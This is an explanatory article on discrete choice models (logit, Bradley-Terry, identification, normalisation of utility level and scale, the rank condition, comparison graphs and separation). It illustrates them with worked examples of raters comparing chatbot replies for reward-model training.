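# Recovering reward weights from human choices: what comparisons identify, and what a no-choice option adds

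## How a model turns choices into preference weights

A discrete choice model is a statistical model of how people pick one option from a list, such as a way of getting to work, a brand of detergent or an answer in a survey. Analysts record the attributes of every option, such as price or travel time, and what each person picked. From many such records they estimate preference weights, numbers that express how much each attribute counts for or against an option. Transport planners, energy economists and marketing researchers have relied on these models for decades. Koyejo's *Human Preference Models* recounts, for instance, how the economist Daniel McFadden used them to predict demand for the Bay Area Rapid Transit system before it was built. More recently, AI developers have fitted the same kind of model to people's comparisons of chatbot replies, and they use the result to train language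 models.

Choices determine only some features of the preference weights, however much data is collected, and the analyst has to set others by convention. Which features the choices determine, and whether adding a "none of these" option changes this, depend on how the model infers weights from choices.

### The random utility model

A choice model starts with the choice set, the full list of alternatives on offer in one question. Train's widely used textbook *Discrete Choice Methods with Simulation* requires that the list be finite, that choosing one alternative rule out the others, and that the list include every possible alternative. The last requirement is easy to overlook. If a shopper can leave the store without buying anything, for example, that option belongs on the list.

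Each alternative i has a utility for the person choosing, and the person picks the alternative with the highest utility. The analyst observes only some of what goes into it, so she splits utility in two:

U(i) = V(i) + ε(i)

V(i) is the systematic utility, the part she models. It is usually a weighted sum of attributes, V(i) = β₁x₁(i) + β₂x₂(i) + …, where each weight β is how much one unit of the attribute x adds to V(i). The error term ε(i) stands for everything she does not observe, which she treats as random. Together these assumptions make up the random utility model.

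The idea came from psychology. In 1927, Louis Thurstone proposed that a person who compares two stimuli is comparing two noisy impressions of them. In 1959, Duncan Luce built a theory of choice in which each alternative has a fixed value and people choose it in proportion to that value. McFadden's working paper *Conditional Logit Analysis of Qualitative Choice Behavior* (1972) turned these ideas into a model that economists could estimate, and it became the founding text of the field. In ACCESS Magazine, he later credited Thurstone, Luce and the economist Jacob Marschak.

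Psychologists and economists interpret the error term differently. According to *The Scientific Contributions of James Heckman and Daniel McFadden* (2000), the background paper to their shared economics prize, the psychological tradition held that individual choice is probabilistic. McFadden assumed that each person's choice is deterministic and that the randomness reflects what the analyst doesn't know about the people and alternatives. The formulas are the same under both interpretations. A choice probability of 0.45 may mean that every person picks the alternative 45% of the time or that 45% of people always pick it, and the data can't distinguish these two cases if each person answers only once.

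### The logit and the Bradley-Terry model

In an invented example from AI training, a rater (a person who compares AI outputs to produce training data) reads two replies to the same question and picks the better one. Each reply has two attributes: its number of factual errors, with a weight of −1.0 per error, and its length, with a weight of −0.4 per hundred words.

| | Factual errors | Length | Systematic utility V |
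|---|---|---|---|
| Reply A | 0 | 500 words | 0 × (−1.0) + 5 × (−0.4) = −2.0 |
| Reply B | 1 | 200 words | 1 × (−1.0) + 2 × (−0.4) = −1.8 |

The ratio of the weights gives the trade-off between errors and length. Correcting one error makes up for 1.0 / 0.4 = 2.5 hundred extra words, or 250 words.

If systematic utility were all there was, every rater would choose B. With error terms, a rater chooses A whenever V(A) + ε(A) exceeds V(B) + ε(B), which is to say whenever ε(B) − ε(A) is smaller than V(A) − V(B). To put a number on that probability, the analyst must assume a distribution for the errors. The logit assumes that they are independent draws from a Gumbel distribution, a bell-like curve with a longer tail on the right. The difference between two such draws follows the logistic distribution, whose cumulative probability at a point t is 1 / (1 + exp(−t)). Putting V(A) − V(B) in place of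 t gives

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−[V(A) − V(B)]))

For the two replies, V(A) − V(B) = −0.2, so raters choose A, the accurate but long-winded reply, with probability P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + exp(0.2)) = 0.45. The two-alternative logit is also known as the Bradley-Terry model, after the statisticians who published it in 1952. Equivalently, the model sets the log-odds of choosing A over B equal to V(A) − V(B).

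With more alternatives the same assumption leads to

P(i) = exp(V(i)) / Σ exp(V(j))

where the sum runs over every alternative j in the choice set. Machine-learning researchers know this expression as the softmax. Much of the logit's popularity rests on the fact that it can be written down at all. For most other error distributions the probability is an integral without a closed form, and the analyst has to approximate it by simulation. Train warns that the restrictions which produce a closed form can also make a model unrealistic.

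### Independence of irrelevant alternatives

One of those restrictions is the independence of irrelevant alternatives (IIA), which means that the odds between two alternatives do not depend on what else is on offer. The softmax has this property because dividing P(A) by P(B) cancels the sum in the denominator and leaves exp(V(A) − V(B)).

Bierlaire's *Nested logit models* works through a version of the textbook objection to the logit, in which commuters choose between a car and a bus with equal travel times. The logit predicts a share of one half for each. If half the buses are red and half are blue, and the analyst lists the colours as separate alternatives, all three systematic utilities are equal and the car's predicted share drops to one third. But the colour of the buses gives drivers no reason to switch, so a sensible forecast would leave the car at one half and split the other half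 between the red and blue buses.

The same thing happens with replies. If we add a reply C that is a light paraphrase of A, with the same V of −2.0, the logit predicts shares of 0.31 for A, 0.31 for C and 0.38 for B, down from 0.55 for B before. But raters who preferred B to A would be unlikely to switch to a paraphrase of A. The prediction is wrong because the logit assumes independent errors, while anything a rater likes or dislikes about A that the analyst did not record, she also likes or dislikes about C.

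Gerard Debreu raised the problem in 1960, in a review of Luce's book. Wise and Hausman (1978), in *A Conditional Probit Model for Qualitative Choice*, called IIA "quite unrealistic in many choice situations" and proposed a model whose errors may be correlated. McFadden helped develop the nested logit, which allows some dependence between the errors of similar alternatives. Where IIA holds, an analyst can estimate the weights from a subset of the alternatives. Hausman and McFadden published a test based on this in 1984. The analyst fits the model to all the alternatives and then to a subset, and if the estimates differ systematically, IIA is false for those data.

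Most comparisons of AI outputs involve only two replies at a time, so the objection does not apply in its usual form. Purdue's *Nested logit lecture* notes that a logit with two outcomes can never violate IIA, because any unobserved element that both outcomes share cancels in the difference between their utilities. The logit still constrains how different pairs relate to each other. If the log-odds are −0.2 for A over B and 0.5 for B over a third reply, D, the model requires them to be 0.3 for A over D, and raters' actual choices may not fit that value.

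### Fitting the weights

So far we have used known weights to compute choice probabilities. Estimation uses observed choices to infer the weights. The analyst tries different sets of weights, computes how probable each set makes the choices people made, and keeps the set that makes them most probable. In practice she maximises the log-likelihood, which is the sum over all answers of the logarithm of the probability of the chosen alternative.

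Suppose 1,000 raters compare A and B, and 450 choose A. The log-likelihood is 450 × log P(A) + 550 × log P(B). With the weights in the table, it is −688.1. If the weight on length were only −0.2, the model would predict that 60% of raters choose A, and the log-likelihood would fall to −733.0. The weaker weight on length therefore fits the data much worse, as long as the weight on errors stays at −1.0.

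When utility is a weighted sum of attributes, the best-fitting weights are easy to find. McFadden (1976), in *Quantal Choice Analysis*, observes that the logit's log-likelihood is strictly concave, so it has a single maximum that a program can reach by repeatedly improving the fit. This holds when the attributes vary independently enough across the alternatives. When they do not, many different sets of weights fit the choices equally well.

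A reward model is the same model with a neural network in place of the weighted sum. The network takes a prompt and a response and outputs a single score, which serves as V. *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (2026) accordingly derives Bradley-Terry from a rater's utility plus Gumbel noise. Developers often build the network by taking a pretrained language model, removing its final output layer and adding one that produces a single number (Liu, Shi and Sun, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, 2026). They train it by maximising the log-likelihood of raters' choices. The network computes its own attributes, often thousands of them and all unlabelled, instead of using a supplied list such as errors and length, and the log-likelihood is no longer guaranteed to have a single peak. Developers then use the finished reward model in place of the raters. They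 adjust a language model so that its responses score higher, usually with a penalty for moving too far from the model they began with.

### Identification

Even when an analyst has found the weights that best fit the choices, other weights might fit equally well. To isolate this question, we can assume that the analyst has unlimited answers and so knows every choice probability exactly. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026) do this for reward models in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*. They assume that the true probabilities are known for every pair of candidate responses and ask which scores training would produce.

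Two sets of parameter values are observationally equivalent if they predict the same probability for every alternative in every choice set. No amount of choice data can distinguish them. A weight is identified if it has the same value in every parameter set equivalent to the true one. The same definition applies to quantities computed from the weights, such as the 250 words that one error is worth, and these can be identified even when the individual weights are not. Rawat (2026), in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics*, calls identification the defining challenge of econometrics, in contrast to engineering fields whose researchers can generate as much data as they like from a simulator.

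In a simple case of failed identification, an analyst enters length twice, once in hundreds of words and once in pages of 500 words. Weights of −0.4 per hundred words and zero per page give the same predictions, for all possible replies, as weights of zero per hundred words and −2.0 per page. No number of raters can determine the two weights separately, but their choices do identify the combined effect, which is −0.4 for each additional hundred words.

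Having too little data is a different problem. If only 100 raters compare A and B, the observed share choosing A will typically fall between 0.35 and 0.55, so the analyst can't be sure which reply raters prefer overall. With 10,000 raters, the range shrinks to about one percentage point either side of 0.45. More data reduces this uncertainty, but it doesn't help the analyst who entered length twice. Statisticians therefore treat identifiability and consistency as separate results for the Bradley-Terry model, as *ResponseRank* (2025) does in its appendix. The utilities are identifiable up to an additive constant if the comparisons link all the items. Consistency means that the estimates also approach the true utilities as the amount of data grows.

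The words "in every choice set" matter in the definition of observational equivalence. If ten thousand raters all compare A with B, their choices establish only one number, V(A) − V(B) = −0.2, and many pairs of weights reproduce it. Weights of −0.4 per error and −0.2 per hundred words reproduce it, although they make an error as bad as 200 extra words instead of 250. Weights of +0.2 and zero also reproduce it, although they describe raters who slightly prefer errors and don't care about length. More answers to the same question would not distinguish these weights from the original ones, but they are not observationally equivalent, because they predict different choices in other comparisons. If raters choose between two replies of equal length, one of which has a single error, the original weights predict that 73% choose the error-free reply, while the alternatives predict 60% and 45%.

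Some different sets of utilities lead to the same choices, whatever question is asked. Train writes that utility has no natural level or scale, because adding the same amount to the utility of every alternative changes no one's choice, and neither does multiplying all utilities, including their error terms, by the same positive number.

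## What choices cannot reveal: the level and the scale of utility

Both of Train's claims follow from the rule that a person picks the alternative with the highest utility, since neither change affects which alternative that is.

### The level of utility

Adding a constant c to the utility of every alternative doesn't change a rater's choice. She picks A over B when U(A) > U(B), which is the same condition as U(A) + c > U(B) + c. In the logit model, the constant multiplies every exponential in the softmax by exp(c), and this factor cancels in the division, so the choice probabilities stay the same.

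Adding 10 to the value of both replies raises V(A) from −2.0 to 8.0 and V(B) from −1.8 to 8.2. The difference is still −0.2, so raters still choose A with probability 0.45. Their choices would look the same whether they thought both replies were excellent or both were useless.

Adding the same constant to every option's systematic utility V leaves choice probabilities unchanged for any distribution of the errors, as long as utility is the sum of V and the error. *Yogurts Choose Consumers?* (2021) therefore calls fixing the level innocuous in such models. Some route-choice models instead multiply V by the error, so choices depend on the ratios of systematic utilities rather than their differences. *Generalized Multivariate Extreme Value Models for Explicit Route Choice Sets* (2018) motivates this with two pairs of routes, one with travel times of 1 and 6 and the other with 100 and 105. An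 additive model predicts the same shares for both pairs because the times differ by 5 in each, which is hard to believe. In a multiplicative model, the zero point of V affects the predictions, so the analyst does not have to fix it by convention.

The constant can differ between raters and between questions. Each person compares only the alternatives in front of her, so adding 10 to all of one rater's utilities and 3 to all of another's leaves their choices unchanged. Anything that contributes equally to every alternative in a choice set therefore has no effect on the choice.

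Analysts often give each alternative a constant to capture the average effect of everything the listed attributes leave out, but choices reveal only the differences between these constants. In an example from SAS's *The BCHOICE Procedure*, the manual for a program that fits choice models, commuters travel by car or bus. Constants of 1 for the car and 3 for the bus lead to the same choices as 0 and 2, or any other pair in which the bus's constant is 2 higher. The analyst therefore sets the car's constant to zero, and the bus's constant then measures the bus relative to the car. With J alternatives, she can estimate only J − 1 constants. If the alternatives include a no-choice option, she usually sets its constant to zero, which is harmless unless today's choice affects later ones.

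The same limit applies to characteristics of the chooser. If a commuter's age adds the same amount to the utility of the car and the bus, it cancels when the two are compared. Age can enter the model only where its effect differs between alternatives, for instance as an effect on the utility of the bus relative to the car. Stata's *Intro 8 — Random utility models, assumptions, and estimation* gives the number of coefficients to estimate as k + m(J − 1) + (J − 1), for k attributes, m characteristics of the chooser and J alternatives. For a bus, a subway and a commuter train, with ticket cost as the attribute and age and income as the characteristics, there are seven coefficients: one for cost, two each for age and income, and two constants.

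Unlike "car" and "bus", the replies in our example have no lasting identity, so a rater's age can affect the predicted choice only by changing the weight on an attribute. Suppose the weight on length is −0.4 per hundred words for a 40-year-old rater and −0.6 for a 60-year-old. Because the replies differ in length, the effect of age no longer cancels. The model predicts that 45% of the 40-year-olds and 31% of the 60-year-olds choose A, the longer reply. We can learn from such choices that older raters mind length more, but not whether they like chatbot replies less overall.

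### The scale of utility

Now multiply every utility by a positive number b, including the error term. U(A) > U(B) and bU(A) > bU(B) are again the same condition, and everyone makes the same choice. (A negative b would reverse every choice.)

Setting b = 2 for the two replies doubles the weights to −2.0 per error and −0.8 per hundred words. V(A) becomes −4.0, V(B) becomes −3.6, and the difference V(A) − V(B) doubles to −0.4. The error terms ε also double, so a rater chooses A when 2ε(B) − 2ε(A) is less than −0.4. This is equivalent to ε(B) − ε(A) being less than −0.2, so the probability of choosing A is still 0.45.

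Doubling the weights without doubling the errors is a real change. With standard Gumbel errors, a difference of −0.4 lowers the probability of choosing A to 0.40. In general, if the errors have b times the standard spread, the logit probability is

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−[V(A) − V(B)] / b))

and choices identify only the weights divided by b. Large weights with a lot of noise and small weights with little noise produce the same behaviour. A weight of −0.4 on length is therefore a statement about length relative to everything the analyst does not observe, and it is risky to compare it with a weight from another group of raters, whose choices may be noisier.

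### Fixing the scale by convention

To report any numbers at all, the analyst needs a normalisation, a convention that picks one parameter set out of the many that predict the same choices. For the scale she can fix the spread of the errors, one of the weights, or the length of the weight vector, which is the square root of the sum of the squared weights. Each of these conventions gives different numbers for the same raters:

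| Convention | Weight per error | Weight per hundred words | Error spread (standard Gumbel = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Error spread set to 1 | −1.0 | −0.4 | 1 |
| Weight per hundred words set to −1 | −2.5 | −1 | 2.5 |
| Length of weight vector set to 1 | −0.93 | −0.37 | 0.93 |

Most software sets the scale of utility by fixing the variance of the error terms. In the logit, each standard Gumbel error term has a variance of π²/6, or about 1.6. According to SAS, this makes the weights larger by a factor of √1.6, about 1.3, than in a model whose error terms each have a variance of 1. The gap is wider for the usual binary probit, a two-alternative model with normal error terms, because it fixes the variance of the difference between the two terms at 1, while the difference between two Gumbel terms has a variance of about 3.3. To predict that 73% of raters prefer an error-free reply to an equally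 long one with a single error, the logit needs a weight of −1.0 per error and this probit needs about −0.62. Both weights describe the same raters, so the larger logit weight does not mean that they mind errors more.

With more than two alternatives, the probit lets the errors correlate, and the analyst has to set the level and scale of utility explicitly. *Scalable Bayesian estimation in the multinomial probit model* (2020) removes the level by subtracting the utility of a base alternative from all the others. For four alternatives, the covariance matrix of the errors has ten distinct entries. The subtraction leaves three error differences, whose covariance matrix has six. Setting one variance to 1 fixes the scale and leaves five, so choices can identify at most five covariance parameters, half the original number.

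The nested logit has several scales, since each group of similar alternatives, or nest, gets its own. According to *Nested logit* (2026), the analyst must fix exactly one of them, however many levels of nests there are, and the estimated weights absorb whichever one she fixes. Two analysts who fix different scales can therefore report different weights from the same model and data. Fixing the scale of a nest with a single member doesn't count as the normalisation, because that scale cancels from the choice probabilities.

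Econometricians who avoid assuming a particular error distribution often fix either one weight or the length of the weight vector. *Revisiting Panel Data Discrete Choice Models with Lagged Dependent Variables* (2023) does both. Its proofs set the length to 1 because they rely on earlier theorems that do so. Its simulations and application fix one weight instead, which leaves one fewer parameter to estimate and makes the optimisation unconstrained. The paper describes the two conventions as essentially equivalent as long as the fixed weight is not zero.

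### Willingness to pay

In every row of the table, one error is worth 250 words. Multiplying all the weights by b doesn't change the ratio between two of them, because b cancels. When the denominator is the weight on cost, the ratio is a willingness to pay. If travellers have weights of −0.1 per minute and −0.5 per pound, they will pay 0.1 / 0.5 = 0.2 pounds to save a minute. The 250 words are the same kind of quantity, measured in words instead of pounds.

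Hess (2026), in *Willingness-to-pay space and preference space*, defines willingness to pay as the effect on utility of slightly more of an attribute divided by the effect of slightly more cost, which is a ratio of partial derivatives. In the special case where both enter utility linearly, this is the ratio of their weights. When the logarithm of cost enters instead, willingness to pay also depends on how much the person is already paying. In Hess's example, a traveller facing a cost of 10 values a small time saving at 0.2 per minute. Multiplying by 30 gives 6 for half an hour, but the extra cost that would exactly offset a half-hour saving is 8.2.

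Analysts can compute willingness to pay after estimating the weights, or they can rewrite the model so that it appears as a parameter. For the replies, the rewriting looks like this:

V = −1.0 × errors − 0.4 × length = −0.4 × (length + 2.5 × errors)

The left-hand form is called preference space, and the right-hand form is called willingness-to-pay space when the currency is money. Hess argues that they are usually two ways of writing one model, although many applied papers compare their fit as if they were rival models. The two versions are equivalent if they make the same assumptions about the errors and, up to normalisation, imply the same constants and the same partial derivatives of utility for every person. This condition holds if everyone has the same weights and the weight on cost is not zero. The two versions then have the same maximum likelihood and give the same estimates of willingness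 to pay with the same standard errors. An analyst who finds a difference has either specified two different models or stopped the optimisation too early.

Some of the confusion comes from the multiplier in front of the bracket. Helveston (2022), in *logitr*, starts from a logit with an unknown error spread. Dividing by that spread gives preference space, and dividing by the size of the weight on price gives willingness-to-pay space. He calls the remaining multiplier a scale parameter. Hess replies that it is the weight on price, which the analyst estimates as before. He also rejects a conclusion he attributes to Helveston, that willingness-to-pay space cannot represent groups with different sensitivity to price, and his algebra shows that it can. If richer people care less about price, the analyst should let income modify the price term inside the bracket. If income modifies the multiplier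 instead, it cancels from every ratio and can't affect anyone's willingness to pay.

Equivalence is harder to achieve when weights vary at random from person to person and the analyst assumes a distribution for them. Train and Weeks (2005), in *Discrete Choice Models in Preference Space and Willingness-to-Pay Space*, compared models that place normal and lognormal distributions on the weights with models that place them on willingness to pay. The models in preference space fitted better but implied less reasonable distributions of willingness to pay. Helveston found a similar problem in data on yogurt purchases. When he let the price weight in preference space follow a normal distribution instead of being the same for everyone, the variance of willingness to pay for one brand rose by two orders of magnitude, but it hardly changed in willingness-to-pay space.

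Later comparisons have found that sometimes one version fits better and sometimes the other, and Hess explains why. Assuming that the weights on cost and time are independent implies that cost-sensitive people place a lower value on their time. Assuming instead that the value of time is independent of the weight on cost implies that cost-sensitive people are also more sensitive to time. Either claim may fit a given population better. With lognormal distributions and unrestricted correlations, the two versions are exactly the same model. A better fit is therefore evidence about the assumed distributions, not a reason to prefer one "space" in general.

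### A test for any quantity

Analysts compute many other quantities from estimated weights, and some depend on the convention. Under the general test in Gao (2026), *When "Normalization Without Loss of Generality" Loses Generality*, a quantity can be identified only if it takes the same value at all parameter values that the model treats as equivalent. For the models here, two sets of parameter values are equivalent if we can get from one to the other by adding a constant to all the utilities and multiplying them, errors included, by a positive number.

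Gao defines his classes narrowly, admitting only transformations that preserve all the model's assumptions. Switching from a logit to a probit therefore does not count as a normalisation, even when the two predict nearly the same choices.

We can apply the test to the two replies by comparing the original utilities with an equivalent set, made by doubling each one and adding 10.

| Quantity | Original | Doubled, plus 10 | Passes? |
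|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of choosing A | 0.45 | 0.45 | Yes |
| Sign of the weight on length | Negative | Negative | Yes |
| Extra words that offset one error | 250 | 250 | Yes |
| Systematic utility of B | −1.8 | 6.4 | No |
| Gain in B's utility from correcting its error | 1.0 | 2.0 | No |
| That gain as a percentage of B's utility | −56% | 31% | No |
| Gain in surplus from the correction, in words | 166 | 166 | Yes |

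The percentage is the most misleading entry because it looks free of units. Its denominator is a utility level, which is arbitrary, so here even the percentage's sign depends on the convention used to set that level. Gao compares it to a day that warms from 1°C to 11°C, a rise of 1,000% in Celsius, 53% in Fahrenheit and 3.6% in Kelvin.

The last row is the one that matters most for policy. Surplus is the expected utility of the alternative a person ends up choosing, converted into money. In the logit, if α is the size of the weight on cost and b the error spread, a policy that changes the systematic utilities from V to V′ changes surplus by

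(b / α) × [log Σ exp(V′(j) / b) − log Σ exp(V(j) / b)]

A constant added to all the utilities raises both logarithms equally and cancels in the difference. Multiplying the utilities by a positive number multiplies both b and α by that number, so b / α is unchanged. Measured in length, correcting B's error is worth 166 words per rater. That is less than 250 words because raters who would choose A anyway gain nothing. This result assumes a logit in which length enters linearly and all raters have the same weights. Gao warns that the scale may no longer cancel when weights vary at random. Even in the simple case, choices cannot determine the percentage change in surplus, because the level of surplus contains an unknown constant.

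The test rules out quantities that no data could recover, but passing it does not guarantee that a quantity is identified. For example, the number of words that offset one error passes, but comparisons of A with B alone do not reveal it. Gao also proves that a proper normalisation never changes what is identified. When a paper reports that a utility level is "identified under a normalisation", the level comes from the normalisation.

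### Dividing by a weight that may be zero

Fixing one weight at 1 or −1 means dividing all the others by its size, which is impossible if it is zero. Dividing by any weight near zero also causes problems.

Consider two groups of raters who both have a weight of −1.0 per error, but whose weights per hundred words are −0.01 and +0.01. They make nearly the same choices, picking A over B 73% and 74% of the time. Yet in the first group, 10,000 extra words lower utility as much as one error, while in the second it takes 10,000 fewer words to do so. Changing the first group's length weight to −0.005 would double its figure to 20,000. If the analyst instead fixes the norm of the weight vector, the two groups' vectors point in directions only about one degree apart.

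Gao shows that this distortion also affects estimation. Proofs that estimates approach the true values as data accumulate typically assume that the parameters lie within fixed bounds. Weight vectors of length 1 always do, but ratios can be arbitrarily large, so the analyst has to impose a limit. That limit is an assumption about raters, although it looks like a technical condition. If she assumes that one error is never worth more than 10,000 words, she rules out every population whose weight on length is less than a hundredth of its weight on errors. Confidence intervals also become hard to interpret, because when the weight on length is near zero, a very wide interval for the ratio can correspond to very small differences in behaviour.

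Fixing the length of the vector avoids these problems in estimation, but an analyst who wants to know willingness to pay still needs the ratio. The infinite variances that Helveston warns of have the same source, because a normal distribution for the weight on price puts some people's weights arbitrarily close to zero, which makes their willingness to pay enormous. Hess notes that in willingness-to-pay space, an optimisation program that starts with the wrong sign for the cost weight can drift towards zero while the valuations grow without limit. He adds that some models divide people into classes and allow one class to ignore cost altogether. Willingness-to-pay space cannot represent that class, which preference space represents with a cost weight of zero.

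## What the questions must vary for the weights to be recoverable

The analyst must fix the level and scale of utility by convention, because no question can identify them. What she can then learn about the weights depends on which alternatives people compare.

### The rank condition

When a rater compares two replies, the weights affect her choice only through the differences between the replies. If the second reply has d(error) more errors and d(length) hundred more words than the first, then

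V(second) − V(first) = w(error) × d(error) + w(length) × d(length)

where w(error) and w(length) are the weights. As McFadden notes, the common two-alternative models differ only in the curve that turns this sum into a probability. If the analyst knows the curve, each choice probability tells her the value of the sum, which gives her one equation in the unknown weights.

To solve for all the weights, the analyst needs as many independent equations as there are weights, so the attribute differences between compared alternatives must span every direction in which she wants a weight. This is called the rank condition because the matrix that lists the differences, one pair per row, must have a rank equal to the number of weights. *Preference Modeling with Context-Dependent Salient Features* (2020) proves that the condition is necessary and sufficient even when people notice only some attributes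 in each pair, as long as the analyst counts only the differences they notice. If the differences miss a direction, she can move the weights along it without changing any predicted choice.

Many pairs of weights fit the choices between A and B. Using other replies doesn't narrow down the weights if the second reply in each pair always has one more error and 300 fewer words than the first, as with A and B. The choice probabilities still establish only that w(error) − 3 × w(length) = 0.2. The weights in all three rows below satisfy this equation and predict that 55% of raters choose the second reply.

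| Weight per error | Weight per hundred words | Extra words that offset one error | Share preferring an error-free reply to an equally long one with an error |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1.0 | −0.4 | 250 | 73% |
| −2.2 | −0.8 | 275 | 90% |
| +0.2 | 0 | None | 45% |

The analyst can't tell whether raters dislike errors or slightly like them. Adding pairs with two more errors and 600 fewer words would not help, because the new equation is the old one doubled. To find out, the analyst could add pairs of equal length that differ by one error. Those choices give w(error) = −1.0, and substituting this into the original equation gives w(length) = −0.4.

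An attribute has to vary among the replies in a question. If raters compare two replies of 200 words in one question and two of 800 words in the next, length varies across the data, but the difference in length within each question is zero, so the weight on length remains unknown. A question with three replies can supply two independent equations, since the analyst can compare the chosen reply with each of the others.

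*The Missing Coefficients* (2026) estimates the weights a person puts on several rewards, constraining them to be non-negative and sum to one. This constraint fixes the scale, so choices identify both the weights and how noisy the person's choices are, provided that the differences in rewards span every direction (the rank condition).

### The comparison graph

Sometimes the analyst has no list of attributes and gives each reply its own score, as sports statisticians do with teams. In *Error Bounds for Statistical Estimators in BTL Model*, Li and Xu (2026) treat this as a special case of the weighted sum, in which "being reply A" is an attribute that equals one for A and zero for every other reply.

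The rank condition can then be drawn as a comparison graph, with a point for each reply and a line between any two replies that raters compare. Scores are comparable only within a connected part of the graph. Suppose raters compare A, B and C with one another, and D, E and F with one another, but never compare replies across the two groups. Adding 5 to the scores of D, E and F changes no prediction for the comparisons raters make, so their choices can't show whether D is better than A. Hunter (2004), in *MM Algorithms for Generalized Bradley–Terry Models*, credits this observation to a 1957 paper by Ford. Reward models can have the same problem when raters compare only replies to the same prompt.

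Comparing C with D would join the two groups. Attributes can also link them. If every score is a weighted sum of errors and length, comparisons within the two groups may be enough to identify both weights, which then give the difference in score between A and D. This assumes that errors and length account for all of the systematic utility.

The rank condition matters again when an analyst gives each reply its own score and also includes its attributes, because raising the weight on length has the same effect as raising the individual scores of the longer replies. *Inference in a generalized Bradley-Terry model for paired comparisons with covariates* (2025) therefore requires the item indicators and the attribute differences, taken together, to have full rank. An attribute that changes from one comparison to the next can meet this requirement. For example, Butler and Whelan (2000), in *The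 existence of maximum likelihood estimates in the Bradley-Terry model*, discuss taste tests in which people may favour whatever they try first. If people taste the same pair in both orders, their choices can separate the effect of order from the quality of the products.

Even within a connected graph, some differences are much harder to estimate than others. *Bradley-Terry model under general comparison graphs* (Han, Luo and Xu, 2026) treats the graph as an electrical network in which more comparisons between two items mean less resistance. Its bound on the error in an estimated score difference has one term that grows with the square root of the resistance between the two items, and another that depends on how well connected the whole graph is. Suppose raters compare ten replies in a chain, the first with the second, the second with the third and so on, with equally many comparisons and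 equal score gaps at each link. The resistance between the two ends is nine times that of a single link, so the typical error is three times as large. Adding direct comparisons between the ends would reduce that error.

Raters do not need to compare most pairs. If the analyst picks pairs at random, a graph of 10,000 replies becomes connected at roughly 46,000 of the 50 million possible pairs. Han and colleagues show that estimates of all the score differences become accurate as the number of items grows, if the density of comparisons exceeds this threshold by a logarithmic factor and the true scores stay bounded.

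### Unanimous choices and infinite estimates

The rank condition concerns choice probabilities. With a limited number of answers, the estimated weights can diverge even when the questions vary enough to meet the condition.

Suppose ten raters compare two replies of equal length, one of which has an error, and all ten choose the error-free reply. With a weight of −1 per error, the log-likelihood is −3.13. It rises to −0.07 with a weight of −5 and to −0.0005 with a weight of −10. A more negative weight always fits better, so no finite weight fits best. Yet if the true weight is −1, all ten raters will choose the error-free reply about 4% of the time.

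In a model with one score per reply, the same thing happens when one group of replies wins every comparison against the rest. Hunter explains why using the exponentials of the scores, whose ratios are the odds of winning. Doubling the exponentials for every reply in the winning group leaves the predictions within each group unchanged but makes every observed win over the other group more probable, and this holds however many times the doubling is repeated.

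Ford's condition rules this out. It requires that, however we divide the replies into two groups, each group wins at least one comparison against the other. Equivalently, if we draw an arrow from the winner to the loser of every comparison, we can get from any reply to any other by following the arrows. This property, called strong connectivity, is stricter than the connectivity that identification requires, which ignores the direction of the arrows. Ford proved that the condition is necessary and sufficient for a unique, finite maximum-likelihood estimate once the analyst has fixed the level of the scores. *Asymptotic comparison of identifying constraints for Bradley-Terry models* (2022) shows that it doesn't matter whether she sets one score or the average score to zero.

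When the condition fails, some results may still be usable. Butler and Whelan sort pairs of items by whether arrows lead from one to the other, directly or through other items. If arrows lead both ways, the estimated difference between the items' scores is finite. If they lead only from the first item to the second, the model predicts that the first always wins. If they lead neither way, the data don't constrain the probability that either item wins.

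For models with attributes, unanimity can be harder to spot, because a combination of attributes can predict the choices even when no single attribute does. Statisticians call the general problem separation. Sablica, Hornik and Rusch (2026), in *The Geometry of Existence and Uniqueness of Maximum Likelihood Estimation*, give one criterion for a wide class of choice and ranking models. For the logit, a finite estimate exists unless moving the weights in some direction keeps making at least one observed choice more probable and none less probable. A single linear program can check this. They warn that analysts who see enormous coefficients or missing standard errors often blame the optimisation software when the cause is separation.

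Under separation, the likelihood keeps rising as the weights grow in some direction, whereas when the rank condition fails, it is flat in a direction that the questions never test. More answers to the same questions tend to end separation, because some rater will eventually make the less popular choice, but the likelihood stays flat in the untested direction. In 1974, McFadden stated two conditions, one to rule out each problem, as *On the Existence of Conditional Maximum Likelihood Estimates* (2020) recounts.

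Analysts often force a finite answer by penalising large weights. Li and Xu object that, as long as the data remain separated, the size of the estimate then depends mainly on the strength of the penalty. For the ten unanimous raters, whose choices support a negative weight, subtracting half the squared weight from the log-likelihood gives an estimate of −1.6 per error. A penalty one tenth as strong gives −3.4, and one a hundredth as strong gives −5.2.

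### Designing the questions

In an experiment, the analyst can create the variation she needs by writing the alternatives herself. She might write replies with zero, one or two errors at lengths of 200 and 500 words, using all six combinations so that the number of errors is unrelated to length. The six versions also let her estimate a third weight, on the product of errors and length, in case an error matters more in a short reply.

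In practice, questions that only narrowly meet the rank condition give imprecise estimates of the weights. Suppose 1,000 raters each answer one question. Half see pairs in which the second reply has one more error and 300 fewer words, and half see pairs in which it has one more error and 280 fewer words. These differences span both directions, but they are nearly parallel. The standard error, which measures the typical sampling error of an estimate, is about 0.64 for the weight on length and 1.8 for the weight on errors. Both standard errors are larger than the weights.

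The standard errors fall to about 0.04 and 0.10 if half the raters instead compare replies of equal length that differ by one error, and the other half compare equally accurate replies that differ by 300 words. Reaching the same precision with the original questions would take more than 300 times as many answers.

The size of the differences matters too. If the true weight is −1.0 per error, an answer comparing replies that differ by two errors gives about twice as much information about that weight as one comparing replies that differ by one error. A gap of five errors gives less information per answer than either, because almost everyone makes the same choice. The best questions therefore depend on the weights the experiment is meant to discover, so the designer has to start from a guess. Li and Xu add that the usual design criteria rely on large-sample approximations, which may be unreliable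 when cost or fatigue limits the number of answers.

### Choices outside experiments

Outside experiments, attributes usually vary together. Faster journeys tend to cost more, for instance, and longer replies often contain more mistakes. The differences between alternatives then cluster around a line, which makes the separate weights hard to estimate. Dropping one attribute reduces the standard errors, but the remaining weight then includes part of the dropped attribute's effect.

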